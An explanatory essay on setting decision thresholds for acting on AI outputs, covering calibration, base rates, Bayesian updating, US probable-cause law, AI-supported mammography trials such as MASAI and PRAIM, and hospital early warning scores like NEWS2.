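# Matching the strength of AI evidence to the severity of institutional action

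## Scores, thresholds and levels of action

Police forces, hospitals, banks, benefit agencies and online platforms use AI systems to flag people, payments, images and posts that may need a response. The outputs of these systems are uncertain, and the possible responses differ widely in severity. A bank that receives a fraud warning can let the payment through, ask the customer to confirm it, or block the account. A police force can ignore a computer match, investigate it, or arrest somebody. An institution's action levels are its possible responses, ordered from no action to the most severe, and a threshold is the score or probability at which it moves from one level to the next. A weak output can be a good lead, meaning that it justifies looking further, and still be far too weak to justify an arrest or surgery.

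People in medicine, statistics and law have long asked how strong the evidence should be for each level of action. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives an exact answer if the institution knows how likely the flag is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be, but institutions often know neither.

### What the output means

A score is any number that a model attaches to a case. Some scores are probabilities, and some of those are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases given a score of 20%, for example, turn out true. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is a model's ability to give true cases higher scores than false ones. A model can have either quality without the other.

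A similarity score is a model's measure of how alike two items are. Face search software compares a photograph with the faces in a stored gallery and gives each face a score. How often a match with a score of 0.92 is correct depends on the quality of the photograph and, above all, on whether the gallery contains the person, so the score does not mean a 92% chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the person is not in the gallery, the search can still return the most similar stranger.

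A rank only puts cases in order, so a benefit agency that investigates the hundred most suspicious claims each month will investigate a hundred even in a month without fraud. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the limits of a good ranking with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation on 894 women, the model gave a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher probability than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one 91% of the time. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

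A category label, such as "suspicious" or "high risk", usually means that somebody has already applied a threshold and discarded the score. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, describes how an officer stopped a woman on a road trip after she left New Orleans. The officer first said that she had stayed too long in the left lane. Later, by her recollection, he told her that a scan of her number plate had shown suspicious travel patterns, and that he had doubted her story because the plate readers had no record of her in New Orleans. He was satisfied when she produced a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The officer could not have learned from the label whether one in two such drivers, or one in two thousand, was doing anything wrong.

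An institution can compare only a calibrated probability directly with a probability threshold, because only that output estimates how often flags of that kind are true. To convert other outputs to probabilities, analysts take past cases with known outcomes and calculate the share that were true at each score level. The conversion is only as reliable as the record of outcomes, and it may fail when the software is used on a different population.

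### The threshold for acting

Suppose an institution can either act or not act on a flag that is true with probability *p*. If it acts and the flag is false (a false positive), the loss is *F*. If it does not act and the thing sought is there (a false negative), the loss is *M*. Right decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, since the institution pays *F* only in the share of cases where the flag is false. Not acting has an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

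*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If wrongful action and wrongful inaction are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If wrongful action is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is a ninth as bad, the threshold is 10%. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be measured in any common unit. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with the closed-form version of this rule that machine learning has used since 2001.

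Even right decisions often involve some loss. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives the example of a clinic deciding whether to order an expensive test, where the price of the test counts as a loss for sick patients as well as healthy ones. The formula still holds if *F* and *M* stand for the extra loss compared with the right response.

Choosing a threshold of *t* also implies that wrongful action is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as wrongful inaction, an interpretation that *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) applies to clinical prediction. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced rather than conservative surgery when the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. Van Calster and colleagues interpret this as accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. They object to choosing thresholds by statistical criteria, such as maximising the sum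 of the share of true cases caught and the share of false cases cleared, because these criteria do not account for how each error affects patients.

### Adding a check

Most institutions have options between doing nothing and responding in full, such as making a phone call, ordering a second scan or reviewing the file. The losses below are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

| Response | Loss if the flag is false | Loss if the flag is true | Expected loss |
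|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100*p* |
| Check | 1 | 20 | 1 + 19*p* |
| Act | 50 | 0 | 50 − 50*p* |

Checking a true case carries a loss of 20 because the harm continues during the check and checks sometimes miss true cases. Doing nothing is best as long as 100*p* is below 1 + 19*p*, which holds up to *p* = 1/81, or about 1.2%. Acting is better than checking once 50 − 50*p* falls below 1 + 19*p*, at *p* = 49/69, or about 71%. Between 1.2% and 71%, the institution should check. Without the option to check, it should act above a single threshold of 50/150, or about 33%.

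When a check causes little loss, an institution should check at lower probabilities and act without checking only at higher ones. At a probability of 40%, an institution with no way to check should act, because the expected loss is 30, compared with 40 for doing nothing. Checking first reduces the expected loss to 8.6, so acting without checking becomes a mistake. If a model is overconfident, and the cases it marks 80% are true only 40% of the time, the institution will act on people whom it should have checked. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes fixed cost thresholds for the same reason: they depend heavily on accurate probabilities.

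Changing one loss at a time shows which threshold responds to what.

| Losses | Check from | Act from | Single threshold without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2% | 71% | 33% |
| Acting wrongly costs 100 instead of 50 | 1.2% | 83% | 50% |
| Checking a false flag costs 10 instead of 1 | 11% | 67% | 33% |

A more severe response needs stronger evidence, but its severity does not affect the probability at which checking should begin. That probability depends on the loss from checking a false flag, and once that loss reaches 40, checking is not the best option at any probability. At the lower threshold of 1/81, the institution makes 80 needless checks for each useful one. A database query may go unnoticed, but much of the loss from a police visit or a frozen payment falls on the people checked. An institution that counts only its own staff time in such cases will set the threshold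 for checking too low.

The scheme comes from medicine. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of ordering a test. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without further tests. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds. A test therefore has no diagnostic use, however accurate it is, if neither result would move the patient across a threshold. Radiologists sort mammograms into similar bands, with recommendations ranging from routine screening to biopsy. Computer scientists now speak of "three-way decisions", and *CATWAY* (2026) applies them to robots, using a language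 model's calibrated confidence and a table of losses to determine whether the robot carries out an instruction, asks one clarifying question or refuses.

The check is often a human reviewer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives a rule that sends a case to review when the model's probability of error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the expected cost of review. The proof assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the reviewer errs at the same rate whatever the correct answer. Review then improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own judgement, can make that condition fail, because reviewers may accept the model's answer when it is wrong.

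### Rare targets and combined evidence

Suppose a test catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one person in 10,000 is a true case, a million people include 100 true cases, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, so only 99 of its 10,098 flags are right, a little under 1%. This share of flagged cases that are true is the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everyone screened. If one person in ten were a true case, about 92% of the same test's flags would be right.

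In the example with the three responses, the 92% flag justifies acting. The 1% flag falls just below the threshold for a check, so the best response would be to ignore it, even though the test catches 99% of true cases.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the base rate or the costs change. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In the ADNEX validation, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. Suppose a model calibrated in such a group is used at another hospital, where only 5% of tumours are malignant, and gives a patient there a 60% probability of malignancy, which is odds of 1.5. If nothing else differs between the groups, her odds should be divided by about 18, the ratio of the two base-rate odds, which makes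 her probability under 8%. After this correction, a doctor using the 10% threshold would recommend the conservative operation.

Odds also show how evidence adds up. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the flag is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the flag is false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

For the test above, the ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. A positive result therefore changes odds of 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101, which is the 1% probability calculated earlier. If further tests are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, a second positive result raises the probability to about 49% and a third raises it to 99%. With the invented losses, a person stays in the checking band after two positive results and leaves it after a third.

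The multiplication is valid only if each new ratio takes account of the evidence already in hand. Running the same software on the same photograph again will produce the same answer whether or not the match is true, so the second run has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. Human confirmation can add almost as little. When comparing random pairs of faces, an officer might say "same person" for 95% of true pairs and 5% of false ones. That ratio of 19 would raise the probability of a match from 1% to about 16%. But the officer is shown a pair that the software chose by searching a large gallery for the face most like the suspect's, and he knows this. If he says "same person" for 60% of false pairs under those conditions, the ratio is about 1.6 and the probability rises only to about 1.6%, even though the file will record two identifications.

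Corroboration is further evidence that does not depend on the first result, such as a receipt or phone record that places the person at the scene or elsewhere. Police forces have made arrests without such evidence after facial recognition searches.

### Two objections

The formulas so far treat a true flag as a good reason to act, but a correct forecast is not always one. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the scores that American courts use when a judge decides, soon after an arrest, whether to release a defendant or require cash bail. Such a score estimates how likely the defendant is to be arrested again if released, but not how bail would change that likelihood. The paper sorts defendants into four types. The "safe" would not be rearrested either way, and the "hopeless" would be rearrested either way. In "preventable" cases bail averts a rearrest, and in "backlash"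 cases it causes one. A high risk score cannot separate the preventable cases, which call for bail, from the hopeless ones, which call for release.

Whether an action is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces risk. Suppose a rearrest costs society 100 and imposing bail costs 10. If bail would lower a defendant's risk of rearrest from 60% to 55%, its expected benefit is 5, which is less than its cost. If it would lower another defendant's risk from 30% to 10%, its expected benefit is 20, so it is worth imposing. Any threshold based on risk alone that selects the second defendant for bail also selects the first.

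Nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved both on bail terms and after release without them. Imai and colleagues use a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, for some defendants and not for others. Judges were harsher than the score's recommendations. They imposed cash bail where the score recommended release, or would have done so, in 52.7% of all cases decided without it and 46.1% of all cases decided with it. Among defendants whose cases were decided without the score but for whom it would have recommended release, 14.0% of those given bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those let go. The difference could mean that bail does harm, or only that judges gave bail to riskier people. To separate these explanations, the analysis assumes that the files the judges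 read contain everything that influenced both their decisions and the outcomes. This is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere, because the judges decided from the files without a hearing, and the researchers had the same files.

Even then, whether the score helped depends on the losses assumed. The larger the loss assigned to bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the score. Adding a penalty for needless bail widens that range at first, but the effect then fades. The rate of bail under the best policy also changes, sometimes substantially, when the analysis accounts for what bail would achieve. Imai and colleagues' result is a reason to distrust the step from "high risk" to "intervene", but it does not provide a triage score that a court could use. That reason is weaker where the flag concerns a present fact, such as whether a tumour is malignant,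 and a response of known benefit exists.

The other objection concerns the losses themselves, which the institution chooses but may not bear. *F* usually falls on the person wrongly flagged, and *M* on somebody else, such as a future victim, the taxpayer or the bank. Reasonable people also disagree about the size of these losses. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians in different countries would accept for advanced ovarian surgery range from 5% to 40%, or from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to 1.5. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines when a donated kidney should leave the normal order of offers to patients. It sets the loss from wrongly keeping a kidney in that order at 1 and tries values from 0.1 to 9 for the opposite mistake. Across those values, the threshold for keeping the kidney in order falls from 91% to 10%, while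 the predictions stay the same.

This is a serious objection to presenting a threshold as a technical finding, but a weaker objection to using the formula. Any institution that acts on uncertain evidence has a threshold, and refusing to state the losses only hides them. The formula may be the wrong tool for harms that a society will not trade off at all. Many people would say that no number of solved thefts makes up for knowingly jailing an innocent person, and a sum of expected losses can express that only by making *F* enormous.

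### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

American law on police powers also sets different standards of evidence for different actions, but the courts have declined to put numbers on them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A brief investigative stop requires reasonable suspicion, while an arrest requires probable cause, which is more demanding. The theory would predict this ordering, since a wrongful arrest does more harm than a wrongful stop.

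In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine and rolled-up cash in a car carrying three men. None admitted to owning the drugs, and the officer arrested all three. The justices unanimously upheld the arrest of the front-seat passenger, reasoning that any or all of the men could have been involved. They wrote that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages" because it depends on all the circumstances. They also required the belief in guilt to be particular to the person. The formula lacks this condition, so a high enough base rate for a whole group would satisfy it.

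The U.S. Supreme Court has come a little closer to a figure for the lower standard, reasonable suspicion. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy stopped a truck only because its registered owner had a revoked licence. The majority upheld the stop and remarked that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy, but did not say how far short. In *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), the majority reversed a lower court for setting aside individual facts before weighing the rest, and repeated that no "on/off switch" settles such cases. Justice Jackson, dissenting, recalled an older rule that an officer cannot draw reasonable suspicion from a colleague's unsupported hunch. She was writing about a radio call, but an alert that nobody can explain raises much the same problem.

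Courts built these standards around the judgement of officers on the scene. Goldberg observes in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* that police increasingly rely on test results from other sources, such as sniffer dogs, face recognition and DNA matching. The closest the U.S. Supreme Court has come to ruling on a detector with an error rate is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), where it held that a dog's good performance in certification or training can by itself give probable cause for a search, unless the defendant undermines that evidence. The state need not produce a log of the dog's hits and misses on the road. The justices reasoned that such logs mislead, since a dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier.

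Controlled tests can overstate how reliable a drug dog's alerts are on the road, where fewer cars contain drugs. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without. In a training yard where half the cars contain drugs, 90% of its alerts are right. On a road where one car in fifty does, about 15% are. Officers who bring out the dog only when they already have some suspicion will do better than that, but measuring how much better requires results from the road. In a separate opinion in *Glover*, Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion in *Harris*, said that defendants may challenge a stop with "hit rates", the share of similar stops that found what the officer suspected, and that an officer whose own rate is low enough could lose the claim to reasonable suspicion.

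## Breast screening: from probability bands to biopsy

Breast radiologists do what the courts have declined to do and attach a percentage to each level of action. Their scale is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology, the professional body for radiologists in the United States. A radiologist who has examined a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and any further images assigns a category, which comes with a recommended next step. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), from the current edition, lists these categories:

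| Category | Probability of cancer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Incomplete | Not stated | Recall for more images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up after six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
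| 4B Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 Cancer proven by biopsy | Known | Treatment, usually surgery |

In a biopsy, a doctor removes a small sample of tissue, usually with a needle, and a pathologist examines it. Radiologists use category 0 when they see something that needs extra images before they can clear it or place it in a final category. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) point out in *BI-RADS v2025* that radiologists should not use category 0 for a finding that is already suspicious, which belongs in category 4 or 5 without delay.

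The three subdivisions of category 4 help doctors explain the risk, but they all lead to the same action. A woman with a 5% chance of cancer and a woman with a 90% chance both have a biopsy, as does a woman in category 5. No probability read from an image leads directly to surgery. In the scheme of doing nothing, checking or acting, checking therefore covers every probability from 2% up. One reason is that acting wrongly would mean operating on a healthy breast. Another is that a biopsy is useful even when cancer is almost certain, because doctors use it to identify the type of tumour and plan treatment.

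### Why biopsy starts at 2%

By the formula for a single threshold, a biopsy threshold of 2% implies that failing to biopsy a cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A needless biopsy does real but limited harm. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, mention anxiety, uncertainty and the cost of invasive procedures among the effects of false alarms. A cancer left without a biopsy goes on growing, and treatment becomes more burdensome and expensive as it advances. Cancers found between screening rounds, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

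Just below 2%, the alternative to a biopsy is repeat imaging after six months, so the 49-to-1 ratio compares a needless biopsy with a delayed diagnosis. The threshold therefore depends on patients returning for that follow-up. A clinic whose patients often missed the six-month appointment would have reason to offer biopsies at lower probabilities.

A 2% biopsy threshold applies to the least suspicious finding that still calls for a biopsy. Most biopsied findings are well above it, so far more than 2% of biopsies find cancer. Eisemann and colleagues studied women in the German screening programme. Of every 1,000, doctors recalled 41.9 and recommended a biopsy for 10.4, and 6.2 turned out to have breast cancer. The probability of cancer was about 0.6% among all the women, 15% among those recalled and 60% among those sent for biopsy.

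Because a biopsy shows whether a finding is cancer, hospitals can check the printed percentages against their results. Minichetti and colleagues collect studies of breast MRI in which the share of biopsies that found cancer was 2.5% to 14.2% in category 4A, 21.4% to 41.2% in 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% in 4C. Some of the 4A rates exceeded that category's 10% limit, but the rates rose from 4A to 4C and the ranges did not overlap. Category 3 is harder to check because many women with these findings never have a biopsy. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) adds their outcomes to the basic audit, so a practice can see whether fewer than 2% of its "probably benign" findings prove to be cancer.

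### AI scores and the second reader

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the first report on a Swedish trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. That is a lot of work for a small gain, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Programmes could use an AI score to reserve the second reader for the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

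The MASAI trial tested this idea between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The score is a rank, meant to place about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were instructed to view only after reading the image themselves. They were also instructed to recall women whose examinations ranked in the top 1%, labelled 10H, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read, so the same people read for both groups.

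Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |
| 10H (part of 10) | 490 | Two | 136 | 277.6 |

The table converts a rank into rough probabilities. Radiologists read about 5,000 low-scoring examinations for each cancer they found, compared with 14 examinations that scored 10. Even the strongest flag, 10H, was wrong more often than right. Of the 490 women who received it, the radiologists recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 whom radiologists recalled in the AI group.

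These figures include only the cancers that the radiologists found, and a single reader who knows that the score is low may miss some. In earlier studies, the same software version gave a score of 10 to between 87% and 90% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. At that rate, more than half of interval cancers would come from the scores at which MASAI used one reader instead of two. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers.

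*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found in all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers found later.

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
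|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 44% fewer readings and 83 more recalls, of which 76 found a cancer and seven were false alarms. AI-supported screening would pass the trial's preset test if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than the rate under standard screening. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore gives good evidence that removing most second readings did not let many more cancers through, but the 12% difference could be due to chance.

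MASAI also had a narrow setting. Sixteen radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience, read the images at one unit in Malmö. The trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, in a country that recalls few women.

### The German safety net

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues is broader but has a weaker design. It includes 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 on machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the Vara MG software directed their attention.

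The software used two thresholds. It tagged the 56.7% of examinations below the lower one as "normal". The upper threshold controlled a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these examinations without an alert. If she judged one unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion. The software made no suggestion for examinations between the two thresholds.

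Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the score passed the upper threshold 3,959 times. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer. At least 9% of the alerts shown therefore concerned a woman with cancer whom a radiologist had just cleared. That is several times the probability of cancer at which BI-RADS recommends a biopsy, but the alert only prompted radiologists to look again. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

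Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds for those without a verdict. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. In the control group, reading without the AI viewer, they found 25 among the 107,164 that the software would have tagged. The numbers are small and the groups differ, but radiologists would produce the same pattern if they read less carefully after seeing the tag. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations in the AI group. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, but those 20 cancers would have been missed.

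PRAIM's main result, after adjustment, was a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with slightly fewer recalls (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). In the raw data, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and changed their analysis plan to weight the data by the software's tag and by which radiologists had read the images. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, found almost none. That is reassuring, but it is not a substitute for randomisation, which MASAI used. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.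 PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

### Why the evidence can match the action

Both studies could measure how well scores predicted cancer because a recalled woman gets a definite answer about whether she has it. The MASAI trial counted a cancer only when a pathology report confirmed it. A hospital with similar records can convert scores to probabilities of cancer for its own patients.

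Missed cancers take longer to appear. A woman whom screening has wrongly cleared may develop symptoms before her next appointment, and in Sweden a cancer registry records the diagnosis. A cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment, called an interval cancer, is not proof of a mistake, since some tumours grow after the mammogram. Radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) of them (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). A randomised trial does not have to separate missed tumours from new ones, because new tumours should be about equally common in both groups.

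The software's mistakes also do little harm, because a score only changes how much scrutiny an examination gets. A second reading takes a little over a minute, at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, and the woman never notices it. When *F* is that small, a 7% chance of cancer is ample evidence for a second reading. A wrongly high score doesn't lead to a biopsy unless a radiologist agrees. A wrongly low score is more serious, but one radiologist still reads the image.

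*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that also used a score to select women for an extra test. Women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% could join a randomised comparison of MRI with no MRI. An MRI scan costs far more than a second reading, so its threshold should be higher, but it is still a check rather than a treatment.

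### Overdiagnosis

Here again, a correct flag is not always a good reason to act, because some cancers would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. A biopsy does not protect her, because the pathologist correctly confirms the cancer and she then receives treatment that harms her without any benefit.

The concern is mainly about ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which in some women never spread. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women screened with AI and 0.8 per 1,000 screened without it. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. MASAI's extra cancers look more dangerous, and so more worth finding, because 53 of the 76 were invasive. Hernström and colleagues respond that low-grade in situ cancers did not increase, with three in each group, and that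 more than half of the additional ductal cases were high-grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. A European panel concludes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra tumours suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because they were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

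That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Earlier detection would find more small tumours that have not spread, but so would overdiagnosis. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 versus 93, calculated from the rates in Gommers and colleagues' paper). The other 65 or so are some mixture of cancers that the next screening round would have found and cancers that would never have caused trouble.

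The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% also does not establish how much women benefit. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so each overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. A fall in the number of cancers at the next screening round, especially advanced ones, would be better evidence. The triple-negative cases make some benefit likely, but its size is unknown.

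### Scores that shift

A score of 10 marks the top tenth only in a population like the one used to set the scale. The scale was meant to give 70% of women a score of 1 to 7, but in MASAI about 76% scored in that range and 7.2% scored 10. Software updates also shift scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one commercial model on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). A clinic that installs a later version of Transpara is therefore using a slightly different tool from the one MASAI tested.

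Some evidence suggests that AI performance carries over between scanners. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulates an AI second reader on 275,900 past mammograms and finds it at least non-inferior to human double reading (no worse by more than a set margin) for each scanner manufacturer and site. At one site, recalls fell from 9.2% to 7.8% of women and sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.5%. However, a simulation on old records cannot show whether women whom only the AI would have recalled had cancer.

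In practice, hospitals can set the thresholds on local images and monitor them. Vara's developers used German screening data to choose thresholds that would tag 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, although the company updated its models three times during the study. A hospital can see immediately when the share of women in a band changes, but it needs biopsy results and cancer registry data to learn, months or years later, that a band contains more cancers than it used to.

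England is about to run a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (November 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the trial but warns that the software will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

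## Hospital warning scores and chatbot triage

A hospital patient who is stable in the morning can be close to death by evening. Nurses therefore measure vital signs repeatedly, and hospitals need a rule for when a change should bring a doctor. In England the rule is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which involves no AI. It is a published table that matches scores to responses, and AI systems can be judged against it.

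### NEWS2

Nurses score each reading from 0 to 3 and add up the scores, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). They use a separate oxygen scale, which is not in the table, for patients whose blood oxygen target is lower than normal.

| Reading | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
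| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Breathing extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or fewer, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Confused or not fully responsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

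The responses come from the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and its companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

| Total | Observations at least | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any one reading | Every hour | The medical team reviews the patient |
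| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgent assessment by staff trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Urgent or emergency assessment by a team that includes critical care staff |

A patient with a breathing rate of 22 a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a pulse of 105 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1) scores 5, which requires an urgent assessment even though no single reading is extreme. A nurse can add up the score by hand and see which readings produced it. Someone is also responsible for the next step at each score, so a hospital can check afterwards whether staff did what the chart required.

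A NEWS2 total is not a probability. Experts designed the score from clinical experience, and it leaves out age, frailty and blood tests, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out. To find out what a total means, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues calculated several scores for 362,926 stays at seven American hospitals (*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Their main comparisons used the original NEWS, which ranked patients almost exactly as well as NEWS2. A transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward followed within 24 hours for 9.5% of readings with a total of 5 or more, and for 19.1% of those with a total of 7 or more.

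From these numbers, a total of 5 or 6 meant a probability of about 5.4%. By the threshold formula, an urgent review then makes sense if overlooking a deteriorating patient is at least 17 or 18 times as bad as a needless review, which seems reasonable if a needless review takes an hour of a doctor's time. The true probability may be higher, because some of the patients who did not deteriorate were false alarms but others may have recovered because staff came. Hospitals cannot measure a warning score as cleanly as a mammogram score, because the staff's response to a warning can change the patient's outcome, whereas a biopsy result doesn't depend on what the radiologist did next.

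Edelson and colleagues also tested commercial AI scores, at thresholds that caught about half of the coming deteriorations. The Epic Deterioration Index, sold by the electronic records company Epic Systems, did worse than NEWS, and 6.3% of its alerts were correct. eCART, a machine learning model, did better, at 17.3%. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART, which is a reason for caution about eCART's lead and the Epic score's poor result, though AgileMD gains nothing from a good result for NEWS.

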